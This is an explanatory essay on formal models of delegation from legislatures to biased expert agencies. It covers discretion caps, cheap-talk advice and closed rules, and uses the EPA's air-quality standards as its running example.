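# Expertise Versus Bias in Formal Models of Delegation to Agencies

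## Why legislatures hand decisions to agencies that disagree with them

Formal models of delegation describe mathematically how someone with the authority to decide lets someone better informed decide instead. Political scientists use them mostly to study legislatures and the government agencies that fill in the detail of laws, and economists use much the same models for owners and managers. The better-informed party usually wants something a little different, so a legislature that delegates gets a more informed decision, but one that serves somewhat different aims from its own. Researchers use the models to work out how much freedom the legislature should give an agency. Many of the models support what political scientists call the ally principle, under which an agency should get more freedom the closer its preferences are to the legislature's.

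### A statute with no number in it

Section 109 of the United States Clean Air Act, which Congress added in December 1970, directs the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on the concentration of common air pollutants. Congress did not specify the concentrations. The limits must be those that "in the judgment of the Administrator" are "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety, according to the official text in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. In 1977 Congress gave the Administrator a year to issue a short-term limit for nitrogen dioxide. It capped the averaging period at three hours but again left the concentration to the Administrator, who could also decline to issue the limit after finding no significant evidence that public health required one.

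Congress mostly specified procedure. The Administrator has to publish a proposal, take written comments and review every standard at least every five years. A scientific committee reviews the standards on the same schedule and recommends changes, but the Administrator makes the decision. Of the committee's seven seats, at least one must go to a physician, one to a representative of the states' air pollution agencies and one to someone from the National Academy of Sciences.

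Congress had good reason not to set a limit for soot in the law itself. The right limit depends on how much illness the particles cause at each concentration, and researchers slowly work that out, and revise it, using health records and laboratory studies. In *Delegation* (2013), a chapter of his textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, Scott Gehlbach notes that a typical legislator may be poorly equipped to keep up with fast-changing technical or economic conditions, even with a large staff. If Congress had enacted a limit in 1970, it would have stood until Congress found time to amend it.

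An agency's leaders may also not want what Congress would want. In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles, the most harmful part of soot, from 12.0 to 9.0 micrograms per cubic meter. The scientific committee had agreed unanimously that 12.0 was inadequate but split on a new limit, with a majority favoring one between 8 and 10 and a minority one between 10 and 11 (Jones 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). The next year, under a new president, EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own rule. The new leadership argued that its predecessors had exceeded their authority and acted unreasonably by not considering the rule's cost to businesses (Daly 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*). The court refused in June 2026 and left the limit at 9.0.

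The statute had not changed between the two positions, and the new arguments concerned legal authority and cost and did not include a claim that soot had turned out to be less harmful. The reversal therefore looks like a change in what the agency wanted. Cost is a natural place for such a difference to appear, since the Act requires limits to be based on health and set without regard to cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* lists this requirement among the recurring points of attention in the process, along with the boundaries on the Administrator's judgment under uncertainty. An Administrator who cares a lot about compliance costs and one who cares little about them can read the same studies and prefer different limits. Congress could not know in 1970 which kind of Administrator would hold the office half a century later.

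### Principal, agent, state

In formal models of delegation, the *principal* holds authority and may hand it over, and the *agent* receives it. Here the principal is Congress and the agent is EPA. The *state*, short for "state of the world", is the set of facts that determine which policy is best, such as the relation between soot and disease. The agent knows the state, or can find it out, and the principal does not. *Expertise* is how much of the uncertainty about the state the agent can resolve. In the simplest models, the agent can resolve all of it.

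*Bias*, usually written as *b*, is the distance between the policy the agent wants and the policy the principal would want if it knew the same facts. The term does not imply prejudice or bad faith. An agency that cares more about asthma than the median member of Congress does is biased in this sense, and so is one that cares more about the coal industry. The definition assumes the same facts in order to exclude disagreements that arise only because one side is better informed, which would vanish if the agency shared what it knew.

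In practice, it is hard to tell disagreements about the state from differences in preferences. The scientific committee's members had the same studies but still disagreed about where the range should lie. Some may have interpreted the evidence differently, and others may have wanted a wider margin of safety. The standard models avoid this problem by assuming that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each state is, and that the principal knows everything except the state, including the exact size of the agent's bias.

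*Discretion* is the set of policies from which the agent may choose without being overruled. Statutes seldom define this set with a pair of numbers. Section 109 uses a phrase about public health, and the courts decide which policies it permits. If judges would uphold any soot limit between, say, 8 and 11 micrograms and strike down all others, a modeler would treat the phrase as a grant of discretion over that interval. However, a set of permitted policies cannot express the ban on weighing costs, because that ban restricts the Administrator's reasons.

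The models also simplify the principal. Gehlbach's chapter, like most of this literature, has a single principal that either acts itself or delegates, whereas Congress has two chambers and several hundred members. The Congress that passes a law is also rarely the one that deals with its effects. A principal that delegates risks what Gehlbach calls bureaucratic drift, in which the final policy differs from the one the legislature wanted.

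### Policies on a line

Modelers take their measure of disagreement from the spatial theory of politics. They represent policies as points on a line. Each actor has a preferred point, called its ideal point, and is worse off the further the actual policy lies from it. For air pollution, the line could run from lax limits on the left to tight ones on the right.

The state, θ (theta), is the policy that is best for the principal given the facts, so it is the principal's ideal point. The agent's ideal point is always *b* higher, at θ + *b*. If soot turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, both points shift to the right by the same amount and the gap between them stays at *b*. In the example used throughout, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to 10. When the policy is *p*, the principal loses (*p* − θ)² and the agent loses (*p* − θ − *b*)².

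Suppose the agent's bias, *b*, is 3 and the state is 4. An agent with a free hand picks its own ideal point, 7, and the principal loses 3², or 9. If the principal had kept the decision and chosen the middle of the range, 0, it would have lost 16, so it gains from delegating even though it does not get what it wants. If the state is 1 instead, the agent picks 4 and the principal again loses 9, when it would have lost only 1 by choosing 0 itself. The loss from the agent's bias is the same in every state, but the loss from the principal's ignorance depends on how far the state is from its guess, which the principal does not know when it decides whether to delegate.

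Older papers describe the same setup in different notation. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, separate a policy from its outcome. A legislature chooses a policy *p*, chance adds a shock ω (omega), and people care about the outcome *x* = *p* + ω. Their examples of shocks are the state of the economy, which changes how much a given tax raises, and the weather, which changes what a given farm program costs. The principal is the whole House of Representatives, which wants an outcome of 0, and the agent is one of its committees, which wants an outcome *x*<sub>c</sub> somewhat above 0. The House therefore needs a policy of −ω, and the committee needs *x*<sub>c</sub> − ω. Replacing −ω with θ and *x*<sub>c</sub> with *b* turns these policies into θ and θ + *b*, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

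### Why the loss is squared

Squaring makes large misses much worse than small ones. A miss of 1 costs 1, a miss of 2 costs 4 and a miss of 10 costs 100. Modelers like the square mainly because it makes averages easy. Under squared losses, the best choice for someone who does not know the state is simply the average of the states they think possible. The expected loss also splits into two parts:

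expected loss = (average miss)² + variance of the miss

If a policy overshoots by 1 or by 5 with equal probability, its expected loss under squared error is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. That loss is the square of the average miss, 3² = 9, plus the variance, which is 4 because each miss lies 2 from the average. An agent that knows the state and always overshoots by *b* produces only the squared average miss, while a principal that guesses the middle of the range is right on average and produces only the variance. Losses from disagreement and ignorance are therefore in the same units, so the modeler can compare them with simple algebra.

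This convenience rests on assumptions about people's preferences, including an aversion to risk. A principal with squared losses would rather accept a certain miss of 3, for a loss of 9, than toss a coin between no miss and a miss of 6, for an average loss of 18. If the loss were the plain distance, the two would be equally bad. Because an expert removes risk, assuming squared losses builds in a high value for expertise. Squaring also makes small disagreements matter less, since a bias of half a unit produces a loss of a quarter of a unit instead of the full half. Both features favor delegating to a well-informed agent whose preferences differ slightly from the principal's.

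A squared loss also makes a limit that is too strict by 2 exactly as bad as one that is too lax by 2, in every state of the world. This is hard to believe for soot, because excessive strictness costs money and excessive laxity causes deaths, and these harms need not be equal. Placing policies on a single line is also a simplification, since a real standard includes averaging periods, monitoring rules and deadlines, and an agency may agree with Congress on some of these and disagree on others. The model can still be useful, but a result that depends on the exact shape of the loss deserves less trust than one that requires only that policies further from the ideal be worse.

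### Why nobody pays the agency for results

When an agent has its own aims, economists usually first suggest paying it to do what the principal wants. One of the standard treatments of this approach is Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). He studied a principal that cannot see what the agent does and can only base payment on results and any other available signals. He included the delegation of decisions among the situations in which this problem arises.

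In the spatial picture, money would work almost too well. Suppose that the principal could charge the agent 2*b* for every unit of policy. With *b* at 3 the charge is 6 a unit. In state 4 the agent would like to choose 7, but by coming down to 4 it gives up 9 in policy terms and saves 18 in charges. A short calculation shows that the agent's best choice is now exactly θ, in every state. The principal gets the expert's knowledge without the expert's bias, and there is no longer any reason to limit the agent's choices. (The scheme requires that the principal know *b* and that the agent weigh money and policy on one scale.)

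Legislatures do not levy charges of this kind. Civil servants mostly earn fixed salaries, and the results that matter, such as prevented illnesses, take years to appear and have many other causes. Even private firms use such schemes less than theory would suggest. In *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employment contracts so often specify a fixed wage. Part of their answer was that employees neglect unmeasured tasks when their pay depends on measured ones. An agency that received a bonus for cleaner readings at its monitors, for example, would have a reason to place the monitors where readings are cleaner. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described moving from narrow models of performance pay to a broader view, in which firms rely heavily on instruments other than money.

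Those arguments concern firms, but applying them to legislatures is a fairly safe analogy. Delegation models take the extreme case and leave out payments altogether, so the principal can only limit the agent's choices. It can fix the policy itself, which leaves the agent no discretion, let the agent choose any policy on the line, or allow only part of the line. If the agent always wants more, the natural limit is a cap on the policy it may choose. Real legislatures also have budgets, hearings and confirmation votes, and later models include some of these.

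### Where the models came from

In Holmström's model of delegation, the principal names a set of permitted decisions and the informed agent picks the one it likes best. His work on the problem goes back to 1977, the year of his Stanford dissertation and the working paper *On Decentralization, Incentives and Control*, and its best-known statement is *On The Theory of Delegation*, published in 1984. In 1987 Gilligan and Krehbiel applied the idea of an informed agent to Congress. They asked why the House, which makes its own rules, would agree to rules that stop it from amending a committee's bill, and they answered with a model in which the committee chooses whether to acquire expertise at a cost to itself. They also recognized that expertise can be misused, quoting the political scientist Richard Fenno's 1966 observation that a subcommittee chairman's reputation for expertise is an asset he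 can manipulate on the floor. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran then turned to agents in the executive branch. In *Administrative Procedures, Information, and Agency Discretion* (1994), Congress chooses how much discretion to give an agency. Their book *Delegating Powers* (1999) added the alternative that Congress always has, which is to write the details itself through its committees. They compared this choice to a firm's decision to make a part or buy it, and they assembled a set of American statutes to check the theory.

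## The basic model: how much freedom to give a biased expert

In the running example, a legislature that does not know the best policy can keep the decision, hand it over entirely, or hand it over with a cap. Let the state θ be equally likely to fall anywhere from −R to R, so a larger R means that the legislature knows less. In the example, R = 10. As before, the agency wants θ + *b*, with *b* above zero, and losses are squared distances.

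### Keeping the decision or giving it away

A legislature that decides for itself picks the average state, 0, so its loss is the variance of the state. The state is spread evenly over an interval of width 2R, and the variance of such a quantity is the squared width divided by 12. The loss is therefore 4R²/12, or R²/3, which is about 33.3 when R is 10. The agency's bias does not affect this loss because the agency has no part in the decision.

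Full delegation produces a loss of *b*² in every state, so it is better than keeping the decision when *b*² is less than R²/3. This holds when the bias is below R/√3, or 5.77 in the example.

This test is lenient, because the legislature still does better by delegating than by guessing when an agency with a bias of 5 moves every policy by a quarter of the whole range. Squared loss favors the agency slightly. If the legislature's loss were the distance itself rather than its square, guessing would give an average loss of 5, and the threshold would drop from 5.77 to 5.

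### Where to put the cap

A legislature can also delegate within limits. Gehlbach's chapter *Delegation* treats such limits as a way to prevent bureaucratic drift. Suppose the legislature permits every policy up to some cap *c*. The agency picks θ + *b* if that is at most *c*, and *c* otherwise. The cap binds, or changes the agency's choice, in states above *c* − *b*.

To find the best cap, consider raising it slightly. Nothing changes in the states where it does not bind. In the states where it does bind, the policy is *c* regardless of θ, so the legislature is in effect choosing one fixed policy for that group of states. Under squared losses the best fixed policy for a group of states is their average. The best cap therefore equals the average policy that the legislature would want in the cases where the cap binds. (Moving the cap also changes which states belong to the group, but in the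 state at the edge the agency wants exactly *c* anyway, so this has no first-order effect.)

The rule does not depend on states being evenly spread. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, derive it for a wider class of distributions and preferences, including biases that vary with the state. In their version, too, the cap is the decision the principal would choose knowing only that the state is high enough for the cap to bind.

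In the running example the rule leads to a short formula. The cap binds in states from *c* − *b* up to R, and the average of those states is the midpoint, (*c* − *b* + R)/2. Setting this equal to *c* and solving gives

best cap = R − *b*

With this cap in place, the binding states run from R − 2*b* to R. They cover a stretch 2*b* wide, which is a fraction *b*/R of the whole range. Within that stretch the policy is right on average, so the loss is only the variance, (2*b*)²/12 or *b*²/3. In all other states the loss is *b*², as before. Weighting the two parts gives

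expected loss = (1 − *b*/R) × *b*² + (*b*/R) × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 2*b*³/(3R)

With a bias of 2, the best cap is 8. In state 5, the agency picks 7 and the legislature loses 4, just as it would without a cap. In state 7, the agency would like 9 but must settle for 8, which cuts the legislature's loss from 4 to 1. In state 8, the legislature gets exactly the policy it wants. In state 10, the policy is 2 too low instead of 2 too high, so the loss is still 4. The best cap never leaves the legislature worse off than full freedom would.

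The formula applies to biases up to R. When the bias equals R, the cap is 0, and the agency, which never wants less than 0, picks 0 in every state, as the legislature could have done without an agency.

| Bias *b* | Loss from keeping the decision | Loss from full delegation | Best cap | Share of states where the cap binds | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 4 | 8 | 20% | 3.47 |
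| 4 | 33.3 | 16 | 6 | 40% | 11.7 |
| 6 | 33.3 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 21.6 |
| 8 | 33.3 | 64 | 2 | 80% | 29.9 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 33.3 |

At a bias of 6, the legislature does worse with full delegation than by keeping the decision, and only capped delegation does better. The same is true of every bias between 5.77 and 10. A legislature that considered only full delegation or none would keep the decision in all these cases and make no use of the agency's expertise.

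The cap matters much less for an agency whose preferences are close to the legislature's. At a bias of 2, delegating without any limit reduces the expected loss by 29.3, and the cap reduces it by only about another half a point. The cap is also easy to get wrong. If the legislature sets it at 6 instead of 8, the expected loss rises back to 4, the same as with no cap.

### More bias, less freedom; more uncertainty, more to gain

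Under the best cap, the agency's choices run from *b* − R to R − *b*. This range is 16 units wide at a bias of 2, 8 units wide at a bias of 6, and shrinks to a point at 10. The legislature's loss rises as the bias grows. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann 2009) describes both effects as properties of Holmström's original model. Political scientists draw the ally principle from them, although in other models a principal's welfare and the discretion it grants need not change together. The result for the cap, at least, extends beyond the even spread. Under Ball and Gao's conditions, an agent whose bias is larger in every state always gets a lower cap.

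Each extra unit of bias adds roughly 2*b*(1 − *b*/R) to the legislature's loss, an amount that is largest when *b* is half of R and close to zero when *b* is near 0 or R. Going from no bias to a bias of 1 raises the loss by 0.93, going from 4 to 5 raises it by 4.93, and going from 9 to 10 raises it by 0.93 again. The increases are small at the extremes because a very close agency does little harm and the legislature has already taken nearly all freedom away from a very distant one. A legislature that can choose between agencies therefore gains most from a slightly closer one when the candidates are moderately biased.

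The gain from delegating is the loss from keeping the decision minus the loss with the best cap:

gain = R²/3 − *b*² + 2*b*³/(3R)

The gain grows with R whenever R is larger than *b*. With a bias of 2, the gain is 5.4 when R is 5, 29.9 when R is 10 and 129.6 when R is 20. With a bias of 6, it is zero when R is 5, because the agency then always wants more than the legislature wants on average, but it rises to 11.7 when R is 10 and 104.5 when R is 20. The same agency may therefore deserve a lot of freedom on a poorly understood question and none on a well-understood one. The cap also rises one for one with R.

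Almost all of this comes from the loss due to guessing, which grows with the square of R. The loss under capped delegation grows too, since the cap binds less often, but it never exceeds *b*². Here, greater "uncertainty" means only that the range of states widens equally on both sides while all states stay equally likely. Anesi and Seidmann showed that other kinds of added risk can reduce the gain when there are finitely many states.

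### Why the permitted policies form one unbroken stretch

A cap is only one way to limit an agency. The legislature could also offer a short list of options, or ban a band of policies in the middle. It could also ask the agency to report the state and then set the policy by a formula announced in advance. An agency that knows the formula will report whatever state yields its favorite of the policies the formula can produce, so announcing a formula is equivalent to offering a set of policies. Researchers can therefore focus on finding the best set.

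(The argument takes for granted that the legislature sticks to its offer. An agency with a bias of 2 that picks 5 has revealed that the state is 3, and at that point the legislature would rather overrule it and choose 3.)

Holmström proved that an interval is the best set when the states are equally likely, losses are squared and the bias is constant. A gap in the middle would increase the legislature's average loss. Suppose the legislature bans policies within a distance *g* of some point below the cap. If the agency's favorite policy lies in the lower half of the banned band, the agency chooses the bottom edge instead, and if its favorite lies in the upper half, it chooses the top edge. Because all states are equally likely, these shifts cancel out, and the policy still overshoots by *b* on average. But the shifts also make the overshoot vary by up to *g* in either direction, which adds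 *g*²/3 to the average loss in the affected states. For example, when the bias is 2, banning everything between −3 and 3 would raise that loss from 4 to 7.

The cancellation fails when high states are rarer than low ones. Drops then outnumber jumps, and the ban pulls the average policy down, which is what the legislature wants. If *f* is the density of the state (how likely each value is) and *f*′ is its slope, the loss added by a narrow gap is approximately

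(*g*²/3) × (1 + *b* × *f*′/*f*)

A gap therefore helps the legislature only where the density falls at a proportional rate greater than 1/*b*. Ball and Gao use the same threshold in their condition for interval delegation to an informed agent with constant bias, and credit Martimort and Semenov with an earlier sufficient condition on the distribution. The density can fall by up to 39 percent per unit of θ before gaps help if the bias is 2, but by only 15 percent if the bias is 6. The simple cap is thus safest for the least biased agencies, where the legislature also gains least from using it.

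### Agencies that react too little

*Random Cap* (2026), a paper on delegation under uncertainty about the distribution of states, says that assuming constant bias rules out more real situations than assuming squared losses does. A single upper limit may be too crude when the disagreement changes with the facts.

Melumad and Shibano (1991) give the classic treatment of such cases in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*. They kept the even spread of states and the squared losses but let the two sides respond to the state at different rates. A cautious agency, for example, might agree with the legislature about the direction of every change but make small adjustments where the legislature would want large ones.

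Suppose that the legislature still wants θ but the agency wants only θ/3. If the agency can choose any policy, it misses the legislature's target by two-thirds of θ, and the expected loss is 14.8. A cap would not help much, because the agency already moves policy too little in both directions. Now suppose that the legislature permits just two policies, −5 and 5. The agency picks 5 when θ is positive and −5 when it is negative. Each option is the average of the states in which the agency chooses it, and the expected loss falls to 8.3. The agency dislikes both options, because it would never choose a policy beyond 3.3 in either direction if it were free to choose. The legislature gains by ruling out the moderate policies that the agency prefers.

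The comparison depends on how strongly the agency's preferred policy responds to the state. If the agency wants θ/2, giving it full freedom also produces a loss of 8.3, so full freedom and the pair of options are equally good. If its preferred policy responds more strongly than that, full freedom is better. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) restates the same dividing line from Melumad and Shibano's model. An interval is best when the principal's favorite policy moves less than twice as fast with the state as the agent's does. When it moves more than twice as fast, the principal should permit at most two policies. In the running example the bias is constant, so both favorites move at the same speed, which is well below the threshold, and an interval is best.

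In the two-option case, the policy jumps at the state where the agency switches from one option to the other. Melumad and Shibano stress this jump, which they found whenever the principal can commit and the disagreement is large enough. A legislative example would be a statute that lets an agency approve or reject but not attach conditions.

### A test for general disagreements

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, kept squared losses but removed most of the remaining restrictions, allowing nearly any distribution of states and any bias that changes continuously with the state. They worked out when delegation has any value, what the best set of permitted policies looks like, and exactly when that set is an interval.

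Their central tool is the backward bias. At a given state θ, it is the probability that the state is no higher than θ, multiplied by a difference: the policy the agent wants in state θ minus the policy the principal would choose if it knew only that the state was no higher than θ. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022), which applies the result to contract regulation, restates the test: if the backward bias is convex (curves upward as θ rises), the best set is an interval, which may shrink to a single policy.

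The earlier results follow from this test. In the running example the backward bias is

(θ + R)/(2R) × [(θ + R)/2 + *b*]

The squared term in θ is positive for any *b*, so the curve bends upward and an interval is best. If the agency instead wants some fraction α of θ, the squared term has the same sign as α − ½, so the curve bends upward only when the agency responds to θ at more than half the legislature's rate. This is the factor of two from Melumad and Shibano's model.

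Alonso and Matouschek also showed that the conditions for an interval hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. They had found an early version of this result in *Relational Delegation* (2004), which studied a different setting, in which a principal deals with a long series of agents, each with the same constant bias. There, a cap was best for small biases under almost all distributions of the state.

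Gaps in the range of permitted policies are most useful when the principal wants a nearly yes-or-no decision and the agent prefers to compromise. A legislature might want a chemical either left alone or nearly banned, depending on how toxic it is, while the agency would tighten the rules gradually as the evidence mounts. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025) solve such an example in *Generalized Delegation*. The state runs from 0 to 1, and the agent wants a policy equal to the state. The principal wants 0 when the state is well below one half and 1 when it is well above, with a steep rise in between. If that rise runs from 3/8 to 5/8, the best rule lets the agent choose any policy from 0 to about 0.07 or from about 0.93 to 1, but bans the compromises in between.

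Price regulation is a less obvious case. A regulator wants a monopolist to charge its marginal cost, but only the monopolist knows that cost. When demand falls linearly with price, a one-unit increase in cost raises the monopolist's favorite price by half a unit and the regulator's by a full unit. The regulator's favorite price therefore moves twice as fast, which is on Melumad and Shibano's dividing line, so the best rule depends on the distribution of costs. If the distribution has a single peak, the best rule is a price cap. As with the legislature's cap, its level is set by an average, in this case the average cost of the firms for which it binds.

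That calculation assumes that the regulator can make the firm operate at a loss. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk compare it with the case in which the firm can shut down. The best cap is higher in that case, because a shutdown eliminates all the benefit of trade, while a price that is somewhat too high eliminates only part of it.

### When the legislature does not know the odds

Computing each cap so far has required knowing how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who knows the range of possible states and the agent's constant bias, but not the probabilities of the states. The principal chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case loss.

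In the units of the running example, the best fixed rule is then to permit everything from −10 to 10 if the bias is at most 10, and to grant no freedom if it is larger. The legislature's worst-case loss is *b*² under full freedom and 100 if it keeps the decision. A cap at 10 − *b* also has a worst-case loss of *b*², so it does no better than full freedom by this measure. The smooth decline of discretion with bias in the basic model thus depends on the legislature having some view of how likely each state is, which it may lack when regulating a new technology.

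He and colleagues found that such a principal can do better by choosing its rule at random. At a bias of 10, where the cap in the basic model leaves the agency no freedom, the legislature could fix the policy at −5 with probability one third and otherwise let the agency choose anything from 0 to 10. The expected loss is then at most 75 in any state, compared with 100 under the best nonrandom rule. The best lottery lowers that maximum to about 67.

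Under the best lottery, the agency can always choose a low default policy and can never choose anything just above it. The agency may also be allowed an interval of higher policies, whose two ends the legislature draws at random. The gap stops the agency from choosing a slightly higher policy when the default is good enough. Legislatures do not usually draw lots over an agency's powers, but other institutions also combine a default with a gap. He and colleagues give the example of a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer and approves a much higher range only for an exceptional candidate.

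## Giving up the decision or only asking for advice

The basic model leaves out the legislature's option of asking the agency for the facts and then making the decision itself. If the agency answered truthfully, the legislature would choose the best policy in every state of the world and lose nothing, whereas it loses *b*² under full delegation. Congress can already hold hearings, order reports and issue subpoenas. Anyone who argues for delegating to an expert therefore has to explain why asking for advice would work less well.

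### Why a biased adviser has to be vague

The agency knows how the legislature will use its report. In the running example with a bias of 2, the agency wants a policy of 3 when the state is 1. If the legislature took every report at face value, the agency would report 3 and get the policy it wants. The legislature could anticipate this and subtract 2 from every report, but then the agency would report 5. Exact reports cannot be both truthful and believed, because the agency would always gain by overstating the state a little.

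Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot check. Lecture notes on the subject from MIT OpenCourseWare trace it to Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that such messages work very differently when interests coincide and when they are opposed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the cases in between. In their model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. They looked for equilibria, in which each side does the best it can given what the other does. In every equilibrium the sender divides the possible states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the true state lies in. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and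 Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired without changing the theorem.)

Vague messages can be credible because they make small exaggerations impossible. An agency with only two messages can exaggerate only by a lot, which in most states would produce a policy even higher than the agency wants.

### Two messages at a bias of 2

With a bias of 2, the agency can credibly tell the legislature only whether the state lies below or above −4. If the agency reports "below", the legislature knows the state is between −10 and −4 and picks the middle, −7. If the agency reports "above", the legislature picks 3, the middle of the range from −4 to 10.

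The agency never gains from sending the wrong message. When the state is exactly −4, it wants a policy of −2, which is 5 away from both −7 and 3, so it does not care which message it sends. When the state is −5, it wants −3, which is closer to −7, so it truthfully reports "below". When the state is −3, it wants −1, which is closer to 3, so it truthfully reports "above".

A boundary at 0 would not work. The legislature would respond with −5 or 5, and an agency in state −1, which wants a policy of 1, would prefer 5 and claim that the state was above 0. The boundary has to be low enough that the agency gains nothing by misreporting. With evenly spread states and squared losses, this requirement makes each interval 4*b* wider than the one below it. At a bias of 2 the difference is 8, so the two intervals are 6 and 14 wide. A third message is impossible because the three intervals would add up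 to more than 24, and the whole range is only 20.

An agency's report of a high state is vaguer than its report of a low state because a high report serves the agency's interest. Gilligan and Krehbiel illustrate this with an agriculture committee that wants higher farm incomes than the House does. When the committee proposes a large increase in subsidies, the House can infer only roughly how badly farmers are doing. A proposal for a small increase is more informative, because the committee has less reason to make it unless farmers are doing well.

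In the example, the legislature's expected loss is 12.3 when it only asks for advice. That is much better than the 33.3 it loses by guessing, but worse than the 4 it loses under full delegation or the 3.47 under the best cap. The agency loses more, 16.3, because a policy that is right on average for the legislature is 2 too low on average for the agency. If the agency could commit to telling the whole truth, it would lose only 4 and the legislature would also gain, but neither can enforce such a commitment.

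Even 12.3 is a favorable figure for advice, because the same model has an equilibrium in which the agency's messages are meaningless and the legislature ignores them. Modelers usually set that equilibrium aside because both sides expect to do best when the messages are as detailed as possible.

### Why handing over the decision does better

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking with delegating and found that delegation is better unless the conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The running example allows a short proof. Let N be the number of messages the agency can credibly send, which is the largest whole number for which N(N − 1) is less than R/*b*. Gilligan and Krehbiel's formula for the House's loss, converted to the units used here, is

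expected loss from advice = R²/(3N²) + *b*²(N² − 1)/3

If the agency has at least two messages, (N² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term alone is at least *b*², the entire loss under full delegation. Since the first term is always positive, any informative advice is worse than full delegation. When R is 10, the agency has two or more messages whenever its bias is below 5.

| Bias *b* | Credible messages | Loss from advice | Loss from full delegation | Loss with the best cap |
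|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.37 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 2 | 12.3 | 4 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 2 | 24.3 | 16 | 11.7 |
| 5.5 | 1 (no information) | 33.3 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| 6 | 1 (no information) | 33.3 | 36 | 21.6 |

Under delegation the agency uses everything it knows and shifts the policy by *b*. Under consultation the legislature removes the shift but loses most of the agency's detailed information, which is worth more than removing the shift. The gap is proportionally widest when the agency's bias is small. At a bias of 0.1 the agency can send ten different messages, yet the legislature's loss is 0.66 with advice and 0.01 with delegation. The legislature has least to fear from delegating to an agency that nearly agrees with it, even though one might have expected advice to be enough in that case.

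Between biases of 5 and 5.77, advice is worthless and full delegation is still slightly better than guessing. Above 5.77, as in the basic model, only capped delegation is worthwhile. Where a cap is impractical, Dessein suggests giving the decision to an intermediary whose preferences lie between those of the two sides. Suppose the agency's bias is 6 and the legislature appoints a decision-maker with a bias of 3. The agency's preferences are only 3 away from this person's, so it can credibly send one of two messages. The legislature's loss is then 26.3, compared with 33.3 if it guesses and 36 if the agency decides.

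The result also depends on there being many possible policies. Suppose the law allows only −5 and 5. An agency with a bias of 2 prefers 5 whenever the state is above −2. The legislature infers that the state is 4 on average if the agency recommends 5, and −6 on average if it recommends −5, so it agrees with either recommendation. Following the agency's advice then produces the same policies as letting it decide. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies two-way choices, such as whether a child protection office should investigate a report. Delegating to a better-informed but biased caseworker helps only if the office would make the same decision as the caseworker after seeing the caseworker's information. In such cases the office would do equally well by asking for a recommendation and following it.

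Chains of command can also change whether delegating is better than asking for advice. Liang considers a minister who hears from an informed junior official only through a senior one. If the two officials are biased in opposite directions, then for some biases the minister does better by keeping the decision and listening to advice.

### The promise not to overrule

Full delegation beats advice only if the legislature can credibly promise to let the agency's choice stand. The legislature will be tempted to correct that choice, because it can infer the state from it. An agency that expects a correction will stop choosing its favorite policy, since its choice now serves only as a report. Without a credible promise, delegation therefore becomes cheap talk, and the legislature's loss rises from 4 to 12.3.

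Gilligan and Krehbiel's paper concerns one such promise, in which the House agrees not to amend a committee's bill. Under this arrangement, called a closed rule, members can only pass the bill as it stands or keep the status quo. Under an open rule, they may amend the bill however they like, so it is in effect advice.

Suppose the status quo is 0, which is also the policy the House would choose on its own, and the committee's bias is 2. If the state is below −2 or above 6, the committee proposes its own favorite policy. The House would like to amend the bill but passes it, because the status quo is worse. If the state is between −2 and 2, the status quo stays in place. If the state is between 2 and 6, the committee proposes 8, which is more than it wants. The House would not pass a more moderate bill, because the committee would also be tempted to propose it in lower states, where the House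 would rather keep the status quo.

In this equilibrium the House loses 6.13, about half of what it loses under the open rule. The closed rule remains better for the House up to a bias of about 3.15 if the committee knows the state in any case, and it can be worth adopting at somewhat larger biases if the committee would not otherwise learn the state. If the House also gave up its right to refuse, it would lose only 4. The right to refuse hurts the House because the committee changes its proposals to get past it. This agrees with Dessein's finding that keeping a veto typically harms the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

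A majority that adopts a closed rule could presumably vote to abandon it, so its promise to keep the rule needs some support. Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that the House makes the promise more credible by giving procedural powers to third parties, such as the Speaker and the Rules Committee. They trace these arrangements to the late nineteenth century. From 1883 a simple majority could adopt a special order for a particular bill, and some of these orders banned amendments entirely. They connect the change to rapid industrial growth, when the effects of new laws were especially hard to predict. The timing fits their model, but it is weak evidence for the informational explanation in particular because, as they acknowledge, parties and congressional careers were changing in the same decades.

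Within a firm, it is harder to see what would make a boss keep a promise to leave a decision to a subordinate. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that nobody can delegate decision rights by contract inside an organization, because the boss can always overturn what a subordinate decides. A legislature that delegates by statute can make a firmer promise, because it has to pass another statute to take a decision back, though a later majority may do so.

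### Formal and real authority

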